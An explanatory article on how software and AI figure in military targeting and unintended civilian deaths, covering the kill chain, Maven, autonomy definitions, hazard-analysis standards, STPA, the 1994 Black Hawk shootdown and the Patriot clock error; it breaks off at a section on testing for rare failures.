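# Military AI and Unintended Civilian Deaths: Software Errors, Misread Commands and Human Oversight

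## How software and AI take part in a military strike

Armed forces use software at almost every step of an attack, including searching satellite images for targets, working out a target's location, recommending a weapon, steering it, and assessing the damage. Some of this software is decades old and does plain arithmetic, and some is artificial intelligence (AI), which here means programs that engineers train on examples instead of writing out every rule. Either kind can contribute to the deaths of civilians whom nobody meant to attack. A wrong digit in a coordinate is enough to cause such deaths, as is a database entry that still lists a clinic as the army depot it used to be.

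The United States uses such software on a large scale, and more is public about its systems than about most. Its main platform for intelligence and targeting is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets over the first 38 days. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, described in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) from the Arizona radio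 station KJZZ. The GAO surveyed one official on each of ten projects, and six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.

### The kill chain, with one invented target

Soldiers call the whole sequence the kill chain, which Al-Monitor (2026) describes as the process from first detection to destruction. The American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list goes back to 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's Chief of Staff, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves". "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

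A hypothetical enemy rocket launcher is mounted on a truck parked under trees about 50 metres from a grain depot. Because the truck can drive off, a strike on it needs what the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls dynamic targeting. Planners usually spend 72 to 96 hours preparing a day's scheduled strikes, but they may have only minutes for a target that appears outside the schedule. They follow essentially the same steps, with less time for each.

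A satellite photographs the area, and a computer-vision program, which labels objects in images, marks the truck as a probable launcher. Maven's screen shows a yellow box around such a detection. Commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images but now receive them in minutes with the detections already marked, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in Defense One (2026).

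Fixing the launcher means establishing what it is and its exact location. Software converts its position in the photograph into map coordinates and combines this with other evidence from the same location, such as a radar return or an intercepted radio call. The copy of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Air Force doctrine calls for identification at three levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is, and, where possible, what its crew intends.

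When the truck pulls onto a road with other trucks, a tracking program has to match it from one video frame to the next and keep track of it when it passes under a bridge.

The doctrine calls the decision step "target". Staff check that the launcher still matters to the commander's plan, that its recorded location is accurate, and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when troops may use force. They also consult the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Maven can rank the available aircraft and missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel, and the user can order the attack from the same screen. Stanley has said that people used to do this work across eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand.

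To engage a target, an aircraft receives its coordinates, the crew or a data link loads them into a bomb, and guidance software steers the bomb as it falls. People may have little to do between approval and firing. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with Palantir's representatives that a person can approve a target and the software can then complete the firing circuit from sensor to weapon. This account comes from the maker and does not show how often troops use the software that way.

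After the strike, a drone films the site and analysts assess the result. Klare writes that in the Iran war the system could process damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. A wrong label that nobody has corrected by this stage can therefore lead to a second strike.

### Four kinds of software

Converting a photograph into coordinates is ordinary automation. The software applies rules exactly as a programmer wrote them. If a rule is wrong, an engineer can in principle find it by reading the code.

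Some recognition software uses machine learning. Engineers give a statistical model many labelled images, adjust it until its output matches the labels, and then use it on new images. No line of the finished program describes what a launcher looks like, so engineers cannot read the code to find out whether it confuses a launcher with a lorry carrying irrigation pipes. In practice, they discover such confusions by testing.

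A decision-support system, such as Maven, gathers information and recommends targets or actions to the people who decide. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Saying "AI"* that such systems have existed since the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees. Developers now add learned recognition and large language models, which are AI systems trained on text to interpret and produce language. In Maven, these models can take in thousands of detections and pick out patterns over time. Wood and colleagues want people to stop arguing about "AI" in general, because a criticism of one type of system may not hold for another. This is good advice for anyone trying to prevent accidents, since careful code review does not fix a poor set of training pictures.

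The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The system does not have to use AI. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on how specifically the operator chose the target. An operator who sends a missile after one particular column of launchers is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the missile homes in by itself. If the operator sends it to search for any launcher of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous, because under the directive a model of vehicle does not count as a specific target group.

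Other governments and writers define autonomous weapons differently. The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) found no settled international definition in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), and Tan still sees no agreement ten years later in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). UNIDIR also noted that the usual definition starts at launch, so it misses many possible failures if software becomes closely involved in choosing targets before then. Maven is now involved in choosing targets at that earlier stage.

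### In, on and out of the loop

The same recognition model can run on an analyst's screen or in the nose of a drone. What differs is whether a person stands between the label and the explosion. The customary terms match the directive's classes fairly well:

| Arrangement | What the person does | Class in Directive 3000.09 | With the invented launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Must approve each attack | Semi-autonomous weapon | An officer picks this truck and orders the strike |
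| Human on the loop | Watches and can stop an attack | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | A drone picks the truck; an operator can call it off |
| Human out of the loop | Has no part after activation | Autonomous weapon without that supervision | A drone searches the area and attacks any launcher it detects |

The match is not exact, since an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may choose a whole group of targets at once.

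American practice may be moving down this table. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, and the new version describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg story in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes human-in-the-loop systems as current practice and AI-initiated action with human monitoring as a future arrangement.

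All three terms concern only the last decision. By the time an officer approves the strike on the launcher, programs have already drawn the box, placed the coordinates and ranked the aircraft. For this reason, CNA (2018), a study from an American institute that analyses military operations, recommends spreading human control over the whole targeting process. Its evidence suggests that final approval alone is not enough, because misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case the supposed gunmen were girls cutting grass with sickles. These were mistakes of human judgment, and they do not prove that a machine would have done better.

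### What counts as unintended

Directive 3000.09 also defines the standard term for such an accident, "unintended engagement", as the US military's use of force against people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". The definition includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", meaning more than the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A bomb that destroys the intended launcher can therefore still qualify if it also destroys half a village.

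Suppose that three workers die in the grain depot. A photograph of the ruins may look the same whether their deaths were unintended, accepted or deliberate. If the bomb landed there because a coordinate was wrong, the deaths resulted from an unintended engagement. If the commander knew that people were probably inside, expected the blast to reach them, and judged that destroying the launcher justified the harm, then the harm was foreseen and accepted, and the weapon worked as planned. If the commander wanted the workers dead, the strike was a deliberate attack on civilians, which is a war crime.

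Better software can prevent a strike on the wrong coordinate, but it cannot stop a commander from accepting too many deaths or intending them. Some strikes involve both a software error and a decision to accept harm. If a program estimates that a depot holds two people and it holds thirty, the commander has knowingly accepted one harm and unknowingly caused a far larger one.

The law of armed conflict places three main duties on an attacker. They are best known from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States never ratified, although it accepts the basic duties as binding.

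- Distinction: attack only fighters and military objects. Civilians are protected unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: do not attack even a genuine military target if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions: do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

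These duties fall on people, and lawyers judge a commander by what he or she knew or should have found out at the time, so a strike on the wrong building is not automatically a crime. The duty to take precautions bears most directly on software, because it raises the question of what checks were feasible before anyone relied on the machine's output. CNA adds that if autonomous weapons came to hit the wrong people less often than soldiers do, using them might itself count as a feasible precaution.

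### Five places where an error gets in

The directive lists many causes of failure, including coding errors, human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations. People who have to stop an error before it reaches a weapon will find it more useful to ask where the error enters.

The error may be in the code. One degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so a program that rounds latitude to three decimal places can shift a point by up to 55 metres, which is more than the roughly 50 metres that separated the launcher from the depot.

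The error may be in recognition, as when a truck carrying pipes is mistaken for a military target even though the calculations are correct. UNIDIR lists civilian objects that resemble targets as a possible cause of failure.

Stored data can be wrong even when everything else works. The records may list the depot as an ammunition store because it was one five years ago. According to a preliminary US assessment, a similar error occurred in Minab, Iran, where outdated maps did not show that a former military building had become a school.

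Equipment settings and displays can also cause errors. An operator may leave the search area from yesterday's mission in the system, or mistake an hour-old position for a current one because the screen shows both in the same colour.

Last, a person or language model turns the commander's order into a task, and can misread it. For example, a commander may tell the crew to hit the launcher "once it's clear", meaning clear of the workers, but the person or model takes it to mean clear of the trees.

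Enemies can use most of these openings on purpose, with a decoy that fools recognition, say, or a false entry in a database.

### One program, many targets

A fault in shared software recurs wherever the same conditions arise, whereas an analyst who misreads a photograph usually spoils only one target. UNIDIR describes systems as tightly coupled when there is no slack between their parts, so that whatever happens in one directly affects the next. It warns that trivial errors in such systems can grow into serious accidents too quickly for operators to respond. The kill chain can be tightly coupled too. If nobody rechecks the launcher's coordinates after the fix stage, any error in them is passed on to the bomb.

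An example with invented figures shows why it matters whether strikes share software. Suppose each of 1,000 strikes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong coordinate. If the errors are independent, one strike goes wrong on average, and the chance of ten or more going wrong is roughly one in ten million. Now suppose all 1,000 strikes run through one program, and its latest update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of shifting every coordinate. The average is still one wrong strike, but the chance of all 1,000 going wrong is about ten thousand times the chance of ten or more independent errors. A commander cannot tell the two situations apart from the average error rate alone. Real faults tend to fall somewhere between them, affecting one map sheet, for example, or one type of vehicle.

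This matters in practice because Maven is used on a large scale. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers that it had about 80,000 by the time of its explainer. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigour, but these figures measure only speed and staffing, and CSIS gives no count of wrong targets.

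An advantage of shared software is that a single correction can reach every user at once, whereas retraining 2,000 analysts would take much longer. But somebody has to notice the fault first. KJZZ reports that when the GAO asked ten officials whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, three did not know.

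## Finding the ways a system could hit the wrong target

Engineers can look for such faults before anyone uses the system. In a hazard analysis, they list the conditions under which the system could cause unintended death, injury or damage, judge how bad each outcome would be, and decide what to change. They do this before testing because testers depend on the list. For example, testers are unlikely to check what happens when a stored record describes a depot that closed years ago unless someone has listed that possibility.

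The US military's standard for this work is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). It defines a mishap as an event that results in unintentional death, injury or damage, which includes an unintended engagement that kills a civilian. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to apply the standard in proportion to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. The standard binds a contractor only when a contract calls for it, so it may not cover decision-support software that an armed force buys as a commercial product.

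### Ranking the hazards

A team assigns each hazard one of four severity categories. A hazard is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, cause permanent total disability, or cause a loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, or injuries that put at least three people in hospital. Marginal covers injuries that make someone miss at least a day of work, and Negligible covers anything less. A hazard that could kill one person gets the same rating as one that could kill a hundred, so the scale gives a team no reason to treat hitting a school as worse than hitting a single car.

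The team also estimates probability, on five levels from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A matrix then combines severity and probability. A hazard that could kill is a High risk if the accident is likely to happen at some time in the life of an item, a Serious risk if it is Remote, and a Medium risk even if it is Improbable. Only a change that makes the accident impossible removes the hazard from the scale, and training and warnings do not count as such a change.

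The standard describes each probability level twice, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet. A Remote accident is unlikely but possible in the life of one item, while across a fleet it can reasonably be expected to occur. A team that pictures one workstation when it rates a targeting program will therefore underestimate the risk.

Remedies for a hazard have a fixed order of preference: removing it from the design, reducing it through design, adding devices that interrupt an accident, adding warnings, and, last, using procedures and training. A program should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for hazards that could kill. Before anyone is exposed to the system, an official must accept any remaining risk, and a representative of the users must formally agree if that risk is Serious or High.

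This edition still appears to be in force, with one amendment, Change 1, issued on 27 September 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that it added a definition of civilian harm and listed civilian-harm requirements among those a program should identify. None of the changes she lists affects the software rules. A year later, DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and described a successor, 882F, as possible but still needing approval. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1 as the most current version. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, still uses 882E.

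### One recognition program, used in two ways

Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from its past failures, but a newly written program has no such history. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. Engineers place each software function in one of five control categories and combine the category with the severity to get an index from 1 to 5. Functions with an index of 1 require the most checking.

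| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no planned way to step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but independent safeguards have time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
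| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. Index 2 leaves out the code analysis, and index 3 leaves out the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing. (A "semi-autonomous" function in this table is one that a safeguard can stop in time. In Directive 3000.09 the same word concerns who chose the target.)

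Suppose a drone carries a recognition program and attacks any rocket launcher it detects. One hazard is that the program mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher while the weapon is armed. This could kill someone, so the severity is Catastrophic. If nothing can stop the attack after launch, the function belongs in category 1. A separate device that could stop the attack in time might move the function to category 2, but the index would still be 1. The team must check the code for mistakes such as a wrong unit, and test the drone on lorries loaded with pipes. If it skips any of this work, it must record a High risk, and the program manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

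If the same program instead recommends targets on an analyst's screen and an officer approves each strike, a program manager could label it Influential, since the software fires nothing. The lorry's driver can still die, but the index drops to 3, and nobody has to analyse the design or the code for safety. Unfinished work then counts as a Medium risk, which the users' representative does not have to formally agree to.

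The in-depth testing, which matters most for the recognition model, remains under the lower label. The loss of code review has a greater effect on the ordinary code around the model, such as the routine that converts a detection into map coordinates. The officer cannot make up for the missing review, because the screen shows a real launcher and looks right even if the coordinates are 50 metres off.

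The lower label is reasonable because the officer can refuse, checking is expensive, and it makes sense to spend most of the money on software that can fire without anyone's consent. The table also has an entry for Influential software with Catastrophic severity, so its writers evidently expected some advisory programs to play a part in fatal accidents.

Even so, category 4 is the wrong label for most target recommendations. The standard reserves it for "safety-related" information, which it defines as having only Marginal or Negligible consequences. Information that can get someone killed is "safety-critical" and fits better in category 3, which requires several independent safeguards. An officer who looks at the same picture from the same database is not an independent safeguard. An instruction to check every recommendation is a procedure, and programs should not rely on procedures alone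 when people could die.

How much an officer's approval protects civilians depends on how many errors officers catch. Suppose the program makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. If officers catch 15, five bad strikes go ahead. If they catch two, 18 go ahead, nearly as many as if the software had fired by itself. The software would be labelled Influential in both cases. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from a think tank that studies AI policy, warns that such systems can lead to misidentified targets even where a human remains formally in control. A sensible rule would be to start at index 1 for every function whose output can reach a weapon without an independent check, and to lower the index only after trials show that officers catch planted errors at the pace of real operations.

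### Looking for unsafe commands

These tables rank hazards that somebody has already thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it out in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. Many older methods start with a part that might break, but STPA starts with the commands that people and computers give, because a harmful command can come from parts that all work as intended. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes human confusion, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and software errors among the problems STPA is meant to find.

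The team decides which losses it wants to prevent and then draws who controls what. For a strike, the basic loop looks like this:

```
   CONTROLLER: an officer, or the weapon's software
   Process model: "enemy launcher here, no civilians near it"
        |                                   ^
        | control actions:                  | feedback:
        | "engage", "abort"                 | video, radar, reports
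        v                                   |
   CONTROLLED PROCESS: the weapon, the target, its surroundings
```

The process model is the controller's picture of the situation. An officer holds it as a belief and a computer holds it as stored values. Accidents often happen when the picture is wrong, as Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, points out. He gives four ways in which a control action can be hazardous, and each one applies to "engage":

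| Type of unsafe control action | Example with "engage" |
|---|---|
| A command needed for safety is not given | An air-defence crew does not engage a missile that is heading for a town |
| An unsafe command is given | An officer orders "engage" while the tracked vehicle is a civilian lorry |
| The command comes too early or too late | The order goes out before the no-strike check is finished, or after the launcher has left and a bus has parked there |
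| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | A laser stops marking the target while the bomb is still falling, or a drone keeps attacking after it has destroyed the launcher |

The wording should be exact. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2023) builds each entry from a source, a type, a command and a context, as in "Computer provides Shift-to-Park cmd while vehicle is moving". The context is the most useful part because it names the condition that the design has to detect. For example, "Officer provides 'engage' while the position is more than two minutes old" leads directly to a requirement that the system track the age of every position.

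The team then asks how each unsafe action could happen. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts the causes into four classes by where in the loop they arise. The officer may misjudge good information, or may receive bad information, such as an old photograph with no date. A correct order may change on its way to the weapon, for example if a digit in the coordinates is lost. Or the weapon may receive the right order and still miss, for example because a fin jams.

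STPA finds hazards only in the parts of the system that the team has drawn. If the diagram leaves out the clerk who updates the target database, the analysis will not show what happens when that clerk is on leave. STPA also gives no probabilities, so teams still need something like the military standard to decide which hazards to fix first.

### The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Most of the dead were soldiers and officials from the fighter pilots' own coalition, and five were Kurdish and Assyrian civilians. The faults that led to the shootdown could also have led the pilots to shoot down a civilian aircraft.

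The helicopters were flying in a no-fly zone that American and allied aircraft patrolled to protect a relief operation. An AWACS, a radar plane whose crew directs other aircraft, was watching the area. Military pilots identify one another partly by identification friend or foe, a radio exchange in which one aircraft sends a query and the other answers with a code. The exchange has several modes, each with its own code. The Black Hawks entered the zone at 09:21 sending the wrong Mode I code for it. The AWACS controllers noted their signals but did not tell the pilots that the code was wrong. They also left the helicopters on a different radio frequency from the one fighters used in the zone.

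At 10:12 the helicopters flew among mountains and disappeared from radar. An officer on the AWACS sent an alert to the senior director's screen, but it disappeared automatically after a minute. At 10:21 a controller on his first mission into the zone assumed that the helicopters had landed and, with the senior director's approval, removed their "friendly" symbols. The instructor who was supposed to supervise him had gone to the back of the plane for a nap. At 10:22 the lead F-15 pilot reported a slow, low-flying contact, and the controller replied that he saw nothing there.

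Both pilots queried the contact. They got no friendly answer in Mode I and only a momentary one in Mode IV. By 10:25 the helicopters' codes had reappeared on the AWACS screens in the place the fighters had reported, but nobody told the pilots. The lead pilot flew past at about 450 knots and called out two "Hinds", the NATO name for a gunship that Iraq used. His wingman answered "Tally 2". He later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters. The fighters fired the first missile at 10:30.

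A broken part may have contributed to the accident, since the Air Force's investigators concluded that the identification equipment had not worked correctly, though they never established why. But the AWACS had received the friendly codes, so its crew had the information that could have stopped the attack. The investigators traced the accident to a lack of clear guidance from the task force. They found that the AWACS crew did not believe they were responsible for controlling Army helicopters or telling other aircraft about them.

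In STPA's terms, the lead pilot gave an unsafe "engage" command because, in his process model, the two helicopters were Iraqi gunships, and the AWACS crew did not give the "hold fire" command that safety required. An analyst drawing the control loop beforehand would have had to ask who tells the fighters where the Army's helicopters are, and would have found that nobody clearly had the job. An analyst who only listed parts that might break would not have asked this question, though the gap is easier to see after the accident than before it.

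### Three explanations of such accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will produce accidents sooner or later, however careful people are. He called these accidents "normal". Tightly coupled systems need central control because small errors spread quickly, while complex systems need decisions by the people on the spot who understand the problem, and an organisation struggles to do both. The Black Hawk case was complex, involving several codes, two frequencies and two services. It was less clearly tightly coupled, since eight minutes passed between the first radar contact and the first missile, and the helicopters were not attacking anyone, so the pilots had time to ask again.

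Scholars of high-reliability organisations reply that some groups run dangerous technology safely for years, such as the crews of the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. These groups defer to whoever knows most, learn from small failures and let authority move between the centre and the front line. The AWACS crew seems to have been the opposite. Its commander was not currently qualified, a beginner was working without his instructor, and people with the relevant information kept quiet. A better crew might well have prevented the shootdown, but the Black Hawks' older radios still could not have reached the F-15s.

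Both theories concentrate on what happens after a system enters service, while the political scientist Jeffrey Ding looks at how it is developed. In *Machine Failing* (2024), he argues that the military usually buys software by a "waterfall" process, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor builds to them, and users try the product near the end. By then a bad screen layout is too expensive to change, nobody has learned how crews will really use the system, and known faults stay in place. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents in which 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affected safety were made during early concept work.

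Ding tests this on four cases. For the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, he relies heavily on an engineer who remembers pleading unsuccessfully for a display feature that he believed, from his own combat experience, crews would need. For the three Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003, he shows that exercises had already revealed identification problems that nobody had fixed, though he accepts that one of the three fits Perrow's theory fairly well. The Patriot evidence supports him less than it first appears to, because if officials had not acted on users' complaints, consulting users earlier might only have produced earlier complaints.

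Ding's clearest case is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The ship's new steering system had touch screens in place of mechanical throttles, and its backup mode let crew members at different stations take over the steering. The designers had not consulted the Navy's own specialists in fitting machines to people. When the Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. But the McCain's crew was exhausted and poorly trained on the system, and the captain had switched to backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards. Ding answers that the captain preferred that mode partly because he could not understand some of the automatic functions.

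Ding's last case is a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, an in-house team that develops in short cycles with its users. The program began to fail under the load of 2,627 flights, and the team fixed it within 12 hours with help from staff at the air operations centre. The case shows that close contact with users speeds up repairs, but it is weak evidence about accidents. It covers one operation of 17 days, and a software error there might have sent a plane to the wrong airport but would not have aimed a weapon. Ding acknowledges both limits.

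A larger difficulty is that waterfall was the normal way to buy military software. Ding would probably have found it behind many systems that never had a serious accident, so finding it behind three that did proves little by itself. He deliberately chose accidents that other scholars had explained with the rival theories, which makes his test harder to pass, but he does not compare accident rates between systems built with and without waterfall. His cases make it plausible that late consultation contributes to accidents, but not how much it contributes or whether it matters more than training or complexity.

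A team can act on his argument without settling that dispute, since inviting a few experienced operators to a hazard analysis takes little effort. Operators know which alarms crews ignore and which settings people forget to change, and they can point these out while the requirements can still change. Short development cycles have a drawback, because every release can add a fault that the last analysis did not cover. The team therefore has to go back to its hazard list each time the software changes.

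## Checking the code and testing for rare failures

After listing the hazards, a team has to find out whether the program contains the faults that could cause them. Engineers can examine the code, or run the program and count its failures. The 1991 failure of a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, is useful for comparing these methods because investigators traced it to one number that the computer stored slightly inaccurately.

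### The Patriot's clock

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. A battery of Patriots, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, was protecting the air base there, but a fault kept it from engaging the Scud. The incident involved neither civilian deaths nor an unintended engagement, but other Patriots in that war were protecting civilians, and the same fault could have let a Scud through to a city.

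According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), when the radar detects something that could be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next. It then filters out everything outside that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, the digits of 0.1 repeat forever (0.0001100110011...), much as those of one third do in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the number short. Working backwards from GAO's figures in July 1992, the computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, concluded that the stored value kept 23 digits after the binary point. The rest of the calculation is simple:

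```
error per tick:        0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds
ticks in 100 hours:    100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
error after 100 hours: 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds
```

(One common retelling, *The Patriot Missile Failure*, has the computer keeping 24 digits after the point. That would give an error of only 0.13 seconds, which does not match GAO's figures.)

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
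|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The 687-metre shift in GAO's table corresponds to a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres a second. The same report also gives the speed as roughly 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres a second, which makes the shift 575 metres, so textbooks that use the lower speed report a little over half a kilometre. Either shift was far too large, because the system lost its target once the gate had moved by half its width. That happened after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

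Skeel traces the tracking failure to an incomplete earlier repair. To cope with fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate routine for converting the clock's count. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, and the programmers missed some of them. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are 0.34 seconds behind, the difference between them is still right. After the repair, the computer subtracted a time that contained the error from one that did not, so the error no longer cancelled out. GAO does not mention this routine and Skeel does not name his source, but his account explains how such a small inaccuracy could do so much damage.

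On 11 February, two weeks before the failure, the Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed a 20 percent shift in the gate after eight hours. The data came from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. American commanders had declined to use recorders because they feared that the devices might shut the system down. At the rate the Israeli data showed, the shift would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, but GAO found that officials had not used the data to work out when the system would become ineffective. They assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time.

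The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but didn't specify how long. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so an instruction to restart every few hours would have kept the gate in place until the corrected software arrived. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. Even a working clock might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds.

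### Which check would have caught it

In a code review, people other than the programmer read the program. GAO's staff confirmed the cause by reading the Patriot's code, so the fault was visible to anyone who knew where to look. But an early reviewer might reasonably have accepted the shortened number, because the designers expected a battery to run for only a few hours in one place. A review of the later repair had a better chance of catching the error, because a reviewer could have searched for every line that converted the clock's count and checked that it used the new routine. Reviewers still miss problems they don't think to look for, and they cannot check a trained recognition model by reading it.

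Static analysis means using one program to examine another without running it. Some of these tools can calculate how large a rounding error could grow, and they check every line, while a tired reviewer may skip some. However, they find only the kinds of fault they were built to find, and they often flag harmless lines. Their results also depend on the values the user enters. If an engineer had entered eight hours as the Patriot's longest run, the tool would have calculated a reassuringly small error.

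Formal proof goes further and shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification. A team that tried to prove that the gate stays centred however long the battery runs would have failed and, in doing so, found the fault. A proof that the target stays inside the gate for the first ten hours would have been correct but would not have helped at Dhahran. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They expected better tools to reduce mistakes in the proofs, but not to remove this mismatch.

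Testers would have been most likely to catch the fault by leaving a battery on for a few days and measuring the position of the gate. They would not have needed to suspect the clock. The Army did run an endurance test afterwards. Such tests are good at finding errors that build up, such as drifting clocks or memory that slowly fills, but they can easily miss a fault that appears only with one map sheet or one type of vehicle. Someone also has to think of running the system for longer than its designers intended, so the hazard list has to include a crew leaving the battery on for a week.

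The length of a test also matters. A blog post, *Floating-Point Arithmetic & the Patriot Missile Failure* (2023), works through a textbook exercise in which the programmers round 0.1 to the nearest available value instead of cutting it off. This reduces the error after 100 hours to 0.086 seconds, a quarter of the original error. By GAO's figures, a battery with that repair would have lost its target after about 80 hours instead of 20, so it would have passed a two-day test and still failed at Dhahran.

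### How many clean trials are enough

Many faults do not build up over time. A program may put a coordinate in the wrong place for one target in several thousand, with no visible pattern. Testers can then only run many trials and count the failures.

Suppose that each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs enough trials that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

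```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p
for p = 1/10,000:  n ≈ 30,000
```

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of clean trials needed is about three divided by the failure rate. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials, or more often, would rarely pass the test, but a pass does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in all to support the same claim.

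Live trials on this scale are hardly possible, since 30,000 of them at ten a day would take more than eight years. A 1-in-10,000 error is not especially rare for a system like Maven, and would probably occur once or twice over the roughly 13,000 targets of the Iran war's first 38 days.

### Why testing cannot show that a failure is extremely rare

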